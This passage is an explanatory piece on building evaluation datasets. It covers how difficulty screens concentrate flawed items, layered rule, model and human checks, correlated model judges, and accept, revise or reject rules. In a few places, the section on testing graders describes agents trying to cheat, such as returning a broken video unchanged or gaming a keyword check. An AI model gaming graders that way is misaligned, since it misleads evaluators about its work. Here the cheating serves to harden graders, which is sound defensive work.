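Suppose there are N candidates. Let π be the share that are flawed, c the share of flawed candidates that survive the screen, and f the share of all candidates that survive. Then N × π × c flawed items survive, out of N × f survivors in total. The error rate among the survivors, θ, is therefore

θ = (N × π × c) / (N × f) = πc / f

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidates are flawed, and that 95% of the flawed and 20% of the sound candidates survive. That leaves 47.5 flawed items and 190 sound ones, so f is 23.75% and

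θ = 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.2375 = 0.20

One in five of the items kept is flawed, compared with one in twenty of the original candidates. The screen added no flawed items and removed a few, but it also removed most of the sound ones.

The error rate rises further with better screening models, because they solve more of the sound items and so fewer of those are kept. The table uses the same 1,000 candidates and assumes that 95% of the flawed ones survive however good the models are.

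| Sound items that survive | Flawed survivors | Sound survivors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5 | 475 | 9% |
| 20% | 47.5 | 190 | 20% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 1% | 47.5 | 9.5 | 83% |

Some flaws make an item easier to pass. If a grader is too loose or a header gives away the answer, models pass and the difficulty screen removes the item. The screen therefore reduces the share of items that are too easy to pass, but it increases the share with wrong reference answers, unclear questions or overly strict graders, because models tend to fail them.

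### A measurement on images

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect with 103 image classifiers. The images came from the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. People have relabelled all 50,000 images in this set twice, so Guo could apply any filter and count the wrong labels among the images that remained. Guo counted a label as wrong if the relabellers did not find an object of that class in the image.

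In the main relabelling, 11.1% of all labels were wrong, compared with 28% for the images that ResNet-50, a common classifier, misclassified. The strictest screen kept the 1,892 images that 66 classifiers, all trained on ImageNet's labels, misclassified. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. In the second, stricter relabelling, the share of wrong labels was 15.7% for all images and 69% for the images kept by the strictest screen.

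These figures imply that only about 21% of the wrongly labelled images survived the strictest screen, compared with 95% in the worked example, as at least one of the 66 classifiers usually predicted the same wrong label. The error rate still rose to 61% because only about 1.6% of the correctly labelled images survived.

Each time a screen halved the number of remaining items, the error rate among them rose by a factor of about 1.4. The factor was 1.34 when Guo added more classifiers and 1.49 when one classifier had to fail on more crops of the same image. At a factor of 1.4, three halvings would multiply the error rate by about 2.7. A curve based on this pattern predicted the results of screens that used other kinds of classifiers on the same images to within 2.4 percentage points on average.

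On other image sets, the curve predicted too few errors for the strictest screens. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, only 0.8% of the labels are wrong, but about half of the images that the strictest screens kept were mislabelled, in one case 7 of 13. The best classifiers get almost every correctly labelled image right, so the screens keep few of them. A low error rate among the candidates therefore does not guarantee a low one among the items kept.

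Released benchmarks vary in how many flawed items they keep. ImageNet-Hard contains images that the model CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. Guo matched about half of them to relabelled ImageNet pictures, and 32% of the matched images had no correct label among the accepted answers.

ImageNet-A also began with images that classifiers got wrong, but people then selected those that clearly showed a single object. One annotator checked 200 of its images without seeing any model's output and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 that could be decided. ImageNet itself has a similar rate, 11.1%, so there is no sign that this selection process left ImageNet-A with extra errors. Depending on the 60 undecided images, the true share among all 200 could be from 7% to 37%.

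Human curation probably helped, but it may not be the whole explanation. When Guo applied a version of ImageNet-A's screen to ImageNet pictures without any curation, 24% of the pictures it kept had wrong labels, well below the 60% that the curve predicted. This screen limited the classifiers to 200 classes, which reduced the number of pictures kept without making them more likely to be mislabelled.

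AdVQA, a set of questions about pictures, is similar counter-evidence. Its builders kept questions that had fooled a model, then had other people judge whether each was valid. Guo found fewer disputed answers in AdVQA than in VQA v2, an ordinary dataset of the same kind (10.5% compared with 19.2%), despite expecting more. An answer counts as disputed if fewer than half of ten annotators gave it, so it indicates disagreement and not necessarily an error.

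### Evidence from text and code

Guo's results are for images, and the size of the effect may differ for other material. There are fewer direct measurements on text and code, but two recent ones show an effect in the same direction.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training agents, where hidden tests decide whether an agent's fix is correct. They had two language models write alternative fixes that followed the task description, then ran the hidden tests on those fixes. They counted a task as flawed if its tests rejected a reasonable fix, and found 142 flawed tasks in a sample of 512.

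A small model with nine billion parameters attempted each task eight times and never solved 77 of them. Of these 77 tasks, 57 were flawed, or 74%, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. Labels by human annotators from a separate study gave a similar contrast, 61% and 21%. A screen that kept only the unsolved tasks would therefore have raised the error rate from 28% to 74%:

θ = (142/512) × (57/142) / (77/512) = 57/77 ≈ 0.74

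The 28% figure doesn't describe SWE-Gym as a whole, because Zhang and colleagues limited unsolved tasks to 15% of the sample, although these tasks made up 54% of the pool. The comparison between unsolved and sometimes-solved tasks is more informative. Some of the unsolved tasks were not hard. For example, adding one missing sentence to one task's description raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight.

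The second study, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), tested twelve models on 3,076 medical exam questions, and all twelve failed 107 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the reference answer wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of those 107 questions (61%), compared with 60 of the 445 questions (13%) on which the four leading models disagreed. No doctor confirmed these judgements, and a model may make the same mistakes as the models it is checking, so the 61% is a rough estimate.

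Models fail some items because they aren't given the materials needed to answer them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, several of the hardest questions depend on a legal document that the prompt doesn't include.

Other results are lower, partly because they measure something different. *KLEAR* (2026) attributes 342 of 5,808 wrong responses on three Korean benchmarks, about 6%, to defective questions. That share covers all wrong responses, including those to questions that other models answered correctly, so it is weak evidence of how common defects are among the questions a strict screen would keep.

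*Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems, is better counter-evidence. After the main audit, its builders looked at 301 reference answers that neither of two models had matched. They concentrated on cases where the two models gave the same answer, since these seemed most likely to be reference errors, and checked 157 answers by solving the problems independently. Only six, about 4%, were wrong. The earlier audit had probably removed most of the errors that such a search would find.

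### Verifying the survivors

The most direct remedy is to check every survivor before release. In the worked example, reviewers who find and remove 80% of the flawed survivors leave 9.5 flawed items among 199.5, or 4.8%. Checking all 1,000 candidates before the screen would give the same result if reviewers were equally good at spotting flaws in both groups, but they would have to read more than four times as many items. Checking first makes sense mainly when running the screen costs more than the review.

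Items that models fail can still be hard after their labels have been verified. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet pictures that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled class. Another 36 classifiers, which were not used to select the pictures, scored 22% on the full set and 44% on the verified one. Nearly half of their errors on the full set were on pictures with wrong labels.

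If most models agree on an answer that differs from the reference, the item is well worth checking, but their agreement doesn't prove that the reference is wrong. For 94 of the 107 medical questions that every model failed, at least eight of the twelve models chose the same alternative. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a gravity problem on which 27 of 48 runs returned the same incorrect value.

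A manual review of low-scoring questions can also turn up few errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed every multiple-choice question in its statistics exams that at most one model had answered correctly, and corrected two reference answers. The other questions were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the model couldn't see.

### Measuring and reporting

Builders who can't check every survivor can check a random sample and publish the error rate. The sample has to come from the survivors. Suppose reviewers check the 1,000 candidates before the screen and remove 40 of the 50 flawed ones. A sample taken then would put the error rate at about 1%, but the rate among the survivors would be 4.8%.

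Guo also suggests running the same screen on a dataset with known errors and reporting how many of them remain. The result is a useful warning, but it may not carry over to new material. For example, a medical dataset might be a poor guide to errors in legal questions. Builders of text datasets would also need a thoroughly rechecked text dataset to run the test on.

Another option is to publish all the accepted items, including the easy ones, and record how often models solve each. Zhang and colleagues did this with their audited version of SWE-Gym, which has 1,087 tasks. Their small model never solved 138 of them, sometimes solved 570 and always solved 379. Users can then choose a difficulty range, but if they pick only the unsolved tasks, their selection will again have a higher proportion of tasks with errors the audit missed.

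Keeping the easier items also preserves coverage. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that keeping only the items a model fails can remove every test of a skill the model has already mastered, even if the task requires that skill. A benchmark of maintenance questions could lose every item about reading dates, for example, and would then not detect that a new model misreads them. However, evaluators must pay to run many items that no longer separate the leading models.

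### Fairness between model families

A difficulty screen also puts the screening model at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each solve 70% of the candidate items, and their errors are independent. If a builder keeps only the items that A fails, A scores 0% and B still scores 70%, although the two are equally capable. A newer version of A that has the same result as A on 60% of the items, and an independent 70% chance of solving each of the rest, would score 28%.

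*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested this kind of filtering with older language models. A filtered dataset could be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter. On two datasets, the strongest filters also left all models scoring between about 35% and 45%, so a few items could change the ranking considerably.

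Correcting the labels does not remove the disadvantage. CLIP, the model used to select ImageNet-Hard's images, ranked last of the 103 models in Guo's study. It rose only to 98th after the whole benchmark was corrected.

Filtering out questions with shortcuts also depends on which model is used. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, removed questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges if Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually pick the right answer from the options alone. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4% when shown only the options, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used for filtering, scored 51.5%. Haiku scored low because the questions it could usually answer this way had been removed, so its score did not show that the shortcuts were gone.

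Builders can avoid the most obvious unfairness by leaving the screening models out of the published ranking, as Guo did in the test with 36 other classifiers. If related models remain in the ranking, builders should at least compare their results with those of other families. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety benchmark, made this comparison to check whether filtering had inflated the scores of related models. Excluding the Claude and GPT families, related models averaged 5.96 and unrelated ones 6.17. These averages show no sign of inflation, but they can't rule it out because families also differ in ability.

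Screening with models from several families spreads the disadvantage more evenly. But if the builder keeps only items that every model fails, fewer sound items survive and a larger share of the remaining items is flawed, so the set needs more checking afterwards. Keeping items that at least one family fails would retain more sound items, but also more items that are easy for some models.

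## Which checks can rules make, and which need a model or a person?

Checking every item that survives a difficulty screen takes a lot of work, so dataset builders rarely leave all of it to people. Scripts run the rule-based checks, which give the same result every time. In model screens, a language model judges a candidate item or tries to answer it. People make the remaining decisions.

| Check | Usual checker | Typical mistake |
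|---|---|---|
| Format and missing fields | Rule | Passes a well-formed item with a wrong answer |
| Duplicates | Rule | Misses a paraphrase, or merges two questions that differ only in a date |
| Exact quotation | Rule | Rejects a faithful quotation that skips a few words |
| Working reference code | Rule | Passes code that runs but calculates the wrong thing |
| Leaked answer | Rule | Misses a hint in different words |
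| Support for the answer | Model | Accepts a plausible claim that goes beyond the passage |
| Ambiguity | Model | Overlooks a second reading, or objects to a clear question |
| Attempted solution | Model | Makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer |
| Realism | Person | Takes fluent wording for a realistic request |
| Domain correctness | Person | Relies on memory and misses a detail in the source |
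| Borderline cases | Person | Adopts a verdict that a model has already given |

A rule works if someone can say in advance exactly what counts as a failure. Its mistakes are also the easiest to fix, because it repeats them on every similar item, and the builder can correct the script and rerun it. A model is more useful when the check depends on meaning and the necessary evidence fits in the prompt. People are needed when the verdict depends on something outside the item, such as whether an accountant would ever do the task.

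Rules can check more than formatting. Kong, Yao and colleagues (2026) built 240 tasks for *TimeSage-MT* in which an agent analyzes a series of measurements, such as energy use, over a long conversation. They used 46 rule-based checks in ten categories. Some confirm that the data file is unchanged and that the agent can't see the last 20% of the series, which they reserve for scoring. Others confirm that the reference code is valid and that its output contains the numbers in the written dialogue.

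A simple groundedness check compares the dialogue with the code's output. This works because the reference answers come from running the code on the data, and a language model writes only the dialogue and the code. But if the code averages the wrong column, the dialogue can repeat the wrong number and still pass.

### A layered pipeline

A pipeline that uses all three kinds of checker could look like this:

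1. Save a copy of every candidate with its sources.
2. Run the rule-based checks. Repair or reject candidates that definitely fail.
3. Have models check whether the evidence supports the answer, whether the question is clear and whether a shortcut answers it.
4. Have models that did not write the item attempt it with all its materials. Run the grader on good and bad responses.
5. Send every item that a model objected to or was unsure about to a person, along with a random sample of the others.
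6. If two reviewers disagree, ask a third to decide.
7. Return every revised item to step 2.
8. Freeze the accepted items and run the rule-based checks on the final files.

The first reason for this order is cost. Suppose that checks A and B cost c_A and c_B per item and reject shares r_A and r_B of the items, independently of each other. The average cost per candidate is

A first: c_A + (1 − r_A) × c_B

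B first: c_B + (1 − r_B) × c_A

Running check A before check B is cheaper if A costs less per rejected item, that is, if c_A / r_A < c_B / r_B, where c is the cost of checking one item and r is the share of items rejected. For example, a model screen that costs 10 cents per item and rejects 10% of items costs $1 per rejection. A human review that costs $5 per item and rejects 20% costs $25 per rejection, so the model screen should run first.

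The second reason is that some mistakes are harder to undo than others. A later reviewer can still catch a faulty item that a script wrongly passes, but nobody may ever look again at an item it wrongly rejects. Early checks should therefore reject only on definite failures, and builders can restore items from the saved copy if they find a mistake in a rule. The last checks before publication should be strict, because a faulty item can affect published scores before anyone corrects it.

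Step 7 is easy to skip because a revised item has already passed once, but a person who corrects a date in the question may forget to change it in the reference code. In *TimeSage-MT*, Kong and colleagues regenerate any task that fails any part of the model review, then run the scripts on it again. After the human review, they rerun the scripts and the reference code to catch errors that the reviewers' edits introduced.

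### Automatic decisions and referral

A model's verdict can reject an item, accept it or send it to a person. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cookie-Bench*, used all three for a benchmark of 1,000 requests to build web pages and applications. A script first removed duplicates and recorded which request had replaced which, so that someone could reverse a wrong merge. A model then judged each remaining request on seven criteria:

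| Where the model finds a problem | Decision |
|---|---|
| Safety, privacy, ability to run in a browser, or logical consistency | Reject automatically |
| Only in clarity, dependence on outside services, or fit with front-end web development | Refer to an expert |
| Nowhere | Accept automatically |

Automatic rejection makes sense for requests that contain private details, because nobody can take those details back once the dataset is public, while a wrong rejection loses only one request. It makes less sense for unclear requests, which an expert may be able to rewrite. It is also harder to defend when a model judges that a request can't run in a browser, since the model may have failed to find a way to build the page.

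A second model rechecks some of the automatically accepted requests, and experts review a sample of the automatic acceptances and rejections and can overrule them. Experts also check the difficulty and category of the requests that get through, confirm that each one can be built to run in a browser, and make the final decision to admit it to the benchmark.

It is unclear how well this worked. The paper lists unclear requests and dependence on outside services among the main causes of automatic rejection, although under its own rule both should go to experts. Readers also can't calculate the model's rejection rate from the counts. Removing duplicates reduced 1,000 requests to 964, yet the final set again has 1,000, partly because the builders deliberately kept some duplicates.

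### MisleadQA from 1,100 candidates to 984 items

*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes its screen much more fully. The dataset tests whether models are misled by passages that are false, or that are true but answer a different question. One item asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on 1 January 1997, which was $4.25. The true but misleading passage gives the 1998 rate, $5.15, and the false passage gives $5.15 as the rate for 1997.

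For example, the scripts checked that the false passage differed from the correct one only in the answer. None of the 1,100 candidates failed, probably because the builders had written them by the same rules.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then judged every candidate on six criteria, including whether the sources supported the facts and whether only one option was correct. A single "fail" from either model flagged the item. The items came from four sources:

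| Type of question | Candidates | Flagged by Astra | Flagged by Opus | Flagged by both | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wages | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer depends on time or place | 400 | 38 | 162 | 32 | 168 |
| Several things share a name | 200 | 8 | 15 | 0 | 23 |
| Answer depends on another condition | 100 | 72 | 62 | 59 | 75 |
| Total | 1,100 | 118 | 239 | 91 | 266 |

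The models often flagged different items. On questions about things that share a name, they flagged 23 items in total, with no overlap. Astra had helped with the wording of some passages, which might explain why it flagged fewer items overall, but it flagged more of the condition questions than Opus did.

A human reviewer examined all 266 flagged items and recorded a reason for each decision. The reviewer kept 155 because the supposed problem was not real, excluded 64, marked 44 for revision and marked three for further verification. A later review withheld 50 items: the 44 that needed revision, the three that needed verification and three that the reviewer had originally kept. Two others also turned out to be missing from the release. That left

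1,100 − 64 − 50 − 2 = 984 items.

The reviewer dismissed 58% of the flags, so treating every flag as a defect would have been a mistake. Most of the candidates that the models passed went into the dataset without a person reading them during the screen. These make up at least 832 of the 984 released items, although people later audited a sample of 150. An "uncertain" answer from a model was not enough to flag an item, but sending those items to the reviewer too would have been safer.

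### Discarding every flagged item

*CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) had too many candidates for this kind of review, because GPT-5 had written more than 60,000 claims to be checked against large databases. Three small models from Microsoft, xAI and Mistral judged whether each claim had the right label and made sense on its own. The prompt told them to answer "no" if unsure, and one objection was enough to discard a claim. This removed about 14% of the claims.

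Theologitis and colleagues tested the panel on 150 claims that people had labelled. Four had a problem, and the panel caught all four. This is encouraging but weak evidence. A panel that catches 70% of faulty claims would catch four out of four about 24% of the time:

0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

Discarding every flagged item is reasonable when candidates are plentiful and easy to produce. Under that rule, MisleadQA would have lost 266 candidates instead of 116. It would also have become less varied. The models flagged none of the minimum-wage questions, so their share of the main set (959 items, excluding the condition questions) would have risen from 42% to 49%.

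The ClaimDB panel also could not catch wrong answers in the source dataset, and adding more models would not have helped, because each judge checked the new claim against a question and answer taken from that dataset. If the question was about the mayor of Seattle but the original database query had returned the mayor of Portland, all three judges would approve a claim based on the wrong answer. Theologitis and colleagues reduced this risk by drawing their test sets from a part of the source dataset that other researchers had already cleaned up.

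### Human review and tests of the grader

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relied much more on people. Its tasks require a model to plan how to use a set of tools. Scripts removed items with formatting errors or calls to tools that did not exist. Two model-based checks followed, one for whether the request and tools were reasonable and one for errors in the recorded solution.

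After that, two of three authors independently reviewed each of the 1,109 tasks that require a complete plan, and the third settled any disagreement. If an author corrected a task, another author checked the whole task again. Using a different author makes sense because someone who has just fixed one fault tends to read the rest of the task less critically.

The procedure required at least 2,218 reviews, or about 739 per author. Two reviewers can catch each other's oversights, but both reviewers here had helped create the benchmark, so an attempt by an outside solver would still be useful.

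In *AgenticVBench*, experts turned professional judgement into checks that others could repeat. Video editors rewrote vague criteria such as "good pacing" as yes-or-no questions that a grader could answer from the video. They also rewrote or removed criteria that depended on taste.

In the last of the four gates, the builders tested the grader with a reference solution, malformed files and deliberate attempts to cheat. A good grader gives the reference solution full marks, handles malformed files without crashing, and gives no points for cheating. In the video-repair tasks, for example, an agent that returns the broken video unchanged must score zero.

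The same test would work for the pump item. A reviewer could submit the reference answer, an empty response, and a response that gives the right cause but names all 40 reports as warnings. A grader that only searches for "Report 13" would pass the last one. A person has to think of such tricks, but a script can then repeat the test whenever someone changes the grader.

### Judges that share the generator's mistakes

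A model that checks its own work may miss an error because it repeats the misunderstanding that caused it. In *MS-Exam-Gen*, Basit, Hanif and Shafique (2026) used GPT-5 mini to write and screen multiple-choice questions about brain and spinal scans in multiple sclerosis. The screen accepted 1,935 of 1,950 candidates, or 99%. Basit and colleagues warn that this result shows only that the items are consistent with the stored evidence, not that they are clinically correct.

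A rule-based audit found different kinds of problems in a separate, older pool. It flagged 1,217 of 1,293 items, mainly for cues such as a correct option that was longer than the others. The two pools contain different items, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the audit shows that a word-counting script can expose a weakness in items that look sound to a reader.

On 55 items in the finished set, five models from different developers all chose the same option, which was not the reference answer. No medical expert reviewed the items, so it is unclear whether the reference answers or the models are wrong.

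Choosing a judge from another model family is a sensible precaution, and Kong and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. *Preference Leakage* gives some support for this precaution. It measured how strongly model judges favored models trained on data from a generator related to the judge. The bias averaged 8.9% when the judge and generator belonged to the same series, but 2.8% when they came from different series in the same family. The study is from early 2025 and concerns judgements of responses, so the effect on judgements of test items could be larger or smaller.

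Using judges from different model families does not make them independent, however. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten model judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Judges' errors were clearly more similar within families than across them on one dataset, but slightly less similar on another.

The effective number of judges can be estimated as

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

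where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.391, so nine judges counted as about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. If the errors of a three-model panel were equally correlated, it would count as about 1.7 judges.

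Giving the judges different tasks may therefore help more than adding another model that reads the same prompt. One model could compare the answer with the full source, a second could solve the item without seeing the answer, and a script could recalculate any numbers. The models would still share some misconceptions, but a mistake in one check would be less likely to affect the others.

### Reviewers who have already seen the verdict

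A person adds less protection if they simply adopt the model's judgment. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a model's suggestions swayed crowdworkers who were labelling deliberately ambiguous material. It leaves open whether experts would be more resistant.

Several pipelines could lead reviewers to defer to the model in this way. The human reviewers for *TimeSage-MT* see the reports from the scripts and the model before they decide, and only one person reviews each task. In MisleadQA, the reviewer received only items that a model had flagged, and so had reason to expect a fault in each one. The reviewer still dismissed more than half of the flags, which is good evidence that they did not simply defer to the model. The risk may be greater for items that a model has approved, because a busy reviewer has little reason to look for faults in them.

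*WhoSaidIt* (2026) suggests a simple remedy. Its annotators, who labelled what short texts reveal about the speaker, saw the model's output only after making their own first judgement. The output was still useful because it sometimes included clues they had missed. For example, they had overlooked that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker.

For test items, a reviewer could receive a mix of flagged and unflagged candidates without knowing which is which, record a verdict, and only then read the model's reasons. This takes longer because the reviewer has to find any problems without help, but if the builders keep both the first and final verdicts, they can see how often reviewers change their minds. Including a few deliberately wrong model verdicts would show whether reviewers change their minds because the model's reasons are good or just because the model disagrees.

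## When is an item accepted, revised or rejected?

A reviewer who finds a fault still has to decide what happens to the item. Some faults take a minute to fix, while others leave nothing worth keeping. The recorded decision is the item's *disposition*, and a simple rule covers most cases:

- Accept the item if it passes every criterion.
- Revise it if someone can repair the fault without changing what the item tests.
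- Reject it if nobody can.
- Hold it if the available reviewers lack the expertise to decide.

A revised item must pass every criterion before it is accepted, and it must test the same ability as the original. If a revision turns a question that requires connecting two reports into one that can be answered from a single report, the reviewer should record the original as rejected and put the new question through all the checks as a new candidate. Otherwise the dataset could fill up with easy questions that began as hard ones, with no record of the change.

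Some dataset builders decide by counting faults. For the scenarios in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), three experts each checked eight criteria. They asked for a revision if a scenario failed one to three criteria, and rejected it if it failed four or more or contained a fundamental clinical error. Counting is easy to apply consistently, but it is only a rough guide to whether an item can be repaired, because four small faults can take less work to fix than one wrong assumption.

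### One failed criterion is enough

The table shows how the rule applies to the pump item and its four faulty variants, assuming the dataset tests whether a model can find and connect information in the text of the reports.

| Item | Grounded | Clear | Realistic | Non-trivial | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original pump question | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Accept |
| The same question, but no report contains the quoted warning | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Revise if another report gives a real warning, otherwise reject |
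| The same question, but a second pump also failed in June | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Revise by naming Pump 2 |
| "How many reports contain the word 'bearing'?" | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Reject |
| "Who wrote Report 12?" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Reject |

Shortening the pump question to ask only for the cause would change what the item tests, as would replacing the word count with a question about failed bearings. Either edit would therefore create a new candidate.

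Each faulty variant passes three of the four criteria. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average is 0.75, and a cut-off of 0.7 would accept all four. Multiplying the scores gives the right result, because a single zero makes the product zero:

1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0

Averaging an item's scores across the criteria doesn't work because a strength in one can't make up for a fault in another. If the reference answer is wrong, correct responses are still marked wrong, however realistic the question is.

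Finer scales have the same problem. Reviewers for *SaaS-Bench* score each text-only task from 1 to 3 on six dimensions, such as professionalism and verifiability. A task whose expected result is too vague to check gets 1 for verifiability. If it gets 3 for everything else, its total is 16 out of 18, the same as a task with two slight weaknesses, each scored 2. A cut-off on the total can't separate these tasks, so a minimum for each dimension is better. In *SaaS-Bench*, experts also carry out every task and compare the outcome with the grader's verdict, which would probably expose the vague task.

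The average pass rate per criterion can overstate how many items meet every criterion. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has 240 tasks that require an agent to apply rules, such as tax regulations, to a case described in several files. Two annotators checked each task against five criteria, including whether it had a unique answer. The pass rate averaged 86.1% across the criteria, but only 76.7% of the tasks passed all five.

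If the failures had been independent at the same rates, the gap would have been much wider, with only about 47% of tasks passing every check. The published rates imply about 167 failures among the 56 tasks that did not pass, an average of roughly three per task. A reviewer who finds one fault should therefore finish the remaining checks, because the item may well have others that the writer could fix in the same revision.

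### When the reviewers cannot decide

Suppose a report from early April gives a vibration reading of 7 mm/s for Pump 2 without comment. An engineer might consider this a warning, in which case the pump question has two correct answers. A reviewer who doesn't know what a normal reading is can't tell whether it does, and should hold the item until someone who knows can check it.

Setting items aside for revision can save many of them. In *PhysAlign* (2026), a physics benchmark, a model screened 5,594 candidates and set aside 1,089 for further review. Human reviewers later approved revised versions of all 1,089, which raised the share of candidates accepted from 59.7% to 79.2%. However, a 100% approval rate could reflect either excellent revisions or lenient reviewers.

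*OmniVCBench* (2026), a cell-biology benchmark, had three specialists independently review 7,923 candidate items and kept only those that all three approved. It excluded the 543 on which they disagreed. That loss is small compared with the 6,077 items that remain, but it may remove some of the more subtle questions, on which experts are most likely to disagree.

Reviewers also need to be able to abstain. In an audit of selected questions from *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, experts voted only on items in their own field, choosing to retain, revise or remove each one. When the vote favoured a change, the builders removed the item only if votes for removal outweighed votes for revision. HLE-Verified, a later check of *Humanity's Last Exam*, likewise has a separate class for uncertain items.

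### Why acceptance rates are hard to compare

Published acceptance rates range from under half to nearly all candidates.

| Dataset | Items reviewed | Reported result | Other decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SaaS-Bench* | About 236, estimated from the 106 released | 45% survived | Many tasks went through two or three rounds |
| *STAGE* | 5,010 | 93.4% accepted unchanged, 4.2% revised, 2.4% replaced | Filtering had already rejected 815 |
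| *FinTradeBench* | 403 | 99.3% accepted | Screening had already removed 47 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 240 | 76.7% passed at first, then 95%, then 100% | Failed tasks were revised until they passed |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 1,084 | 96.1% accepted | Reviewers had 93% of the accepted items edited |

An acceptance rate depends on whether it includes candidates removed by earlier screening. *FinTradeBench* began with 450 candidates for its main test set. Screening removed 47 because the financial data could not support them or they repeated other questions. A financial expert then accepted 400 of the remaining 403, which is 99.3% of the questions reviewed and 88.9% of the original candidates. *FinTradeBench* attributes the high pass rate to the earlier screening and warns against applying it to the full collection of 1,400 questions. That collection had a much looser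 check for catastrophic failures, such as an answer about the wrong company, after which the team regenerated 42 responses.

*STAGE* started with 5,825 candidate questions about screenplays and rejected 815 during filtering. Annotators accepted 4,680 of the remaining 5,010 unchanged. They revised 210 to correct the answer, the limits of the evidence or the question-type label, and replaced 120 that were seriously ambiguous. The replacements came from a reserve and had passed the same audit. The final set therefore still has 5,010 questions, so readers can't tell from its size that annotators removed any.

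A high acceptance rate can also reflect extensive revision. Of the 1,084 questions received for the Colombian law benchmark, only 42 were archived, but 971 of the 1,042 accepted questions had been edited at least once. The tasks by Yuan and colleagues reached a final pass rate of 100% because the procedure continued until every task passed. The first-round rate of 76.7% is more informative about the original tasks.

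SaaS-Bench has the lowest rate of the five, at 45%. A language model drafts each task, and a domain expert, called the challenger, looks for faults and rates their severity. A task with a serious fault has to be revised or rejected. A senior expert, the refiner, makes the final decision and states exactly what has to change. The process is demanding, but the rate doesn't show how much of the loss came from strict reviewers and how much from poor drafts.

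"Accepted" does not always mean the same thing. In the FinTradeBench audit, the financial data fully supported 399 of the 403 items, but the expert accepted 400, so at least one accepted item was not fully supported. Some rejected items have nothing wrong with them. *Automated item evaluation* (2026), a study of exam questions, lists "abandoned" as a reason for rejection, meaning that nobody found a suitable use for the question.

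Even with identical definitions, a lower acceptance rate would not prove that a dataset is better. Suppose that 60 of 100 candidates are flawed, and that the reviewers accept all 40 sound ones but miss six flawed ones. Their acceptance rate is 46%, and 13% of the accepted items are flawed. If another team starts with five flawed candidates out of 100 and accepts everything, only 5% of its accepted items are flawed.

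### What 35 rejected items had wrong with them

The reasons for rejection are more useful than the rejection rate because they show builders what to fix. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) recorded these reasons for multiple-choice questions that require an agent to follow citations between scientific papers. Seven computer science graduate students reviewed 1,078 questions, with one reviewer per question, and flagged 116. The lead author then rejected 35 of these and kept the other 81.

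The last column of the table matches their reasons approximately to the four criteria.

| Reason for rejection | Items | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the cited paper was missing or garbled | 12 | Groundedness |
| A cited paper contributed too little to the answer | 6 | Non-triviality |
| The question or answer was too simple | 6 | Non-triviality |
| The answer did not address the question | 6 | Clarity or groundedness |
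| Other faults, such as a wrong number or a second defensible option | 5 | Various |

The largest group of faults came from the software that extracted text from the papers. It had produced empty or incomplete sections, so an agent could not have found the evidence. Park and colleagues describe these faults as roughly half of the total, but their own count is 12 of 35, or about a third.

A reviewer could probably have saved some of these items by extracting the text again, or by rewriting an answer that explained "what" when the question asked "how". Under the rule above, a reviewer would try that first. Rejecting them was still reasonable, because a model had generated the questions and more than 1,000 others remained.

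Park and colleagues did repair faults that didn't affect the question or answer. Each item lists the sections of the papers that contain its evidence, and 72 of these section entries looked suspicious. The lead author corrected the section name in 45, left 19 unchanged and dropped a claim in one. The other seven entries led to the rejection of five items, for example because the evidence was not in the available text.

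The 35 items do not show every way an item can fail, because automated checks had already removed 573 candidates. For 434 of those, three models did not agree on the reference answer even when given the cited papers. None of the 35 failed for lack of realism, but the auditors were not asked to judge it.

Auditors had to flag any question that took longer than three minutes, so they may have flagged some items only because they were undecided. The fact that 81 flagged items stayed in therefore doesn't necessarily show that the auditors were too strict. The lead author reviewed the flagged items further, but those decisions depended on one person's judgement.

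### Items with several versions

Some datasets present the same question in several versions and compare the scores. In Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, each of 1,000 questions appears in four:

- with no added context
- with a hint towards a wrong answer
- with a hint towards the right answer
- with related but irrelevant text

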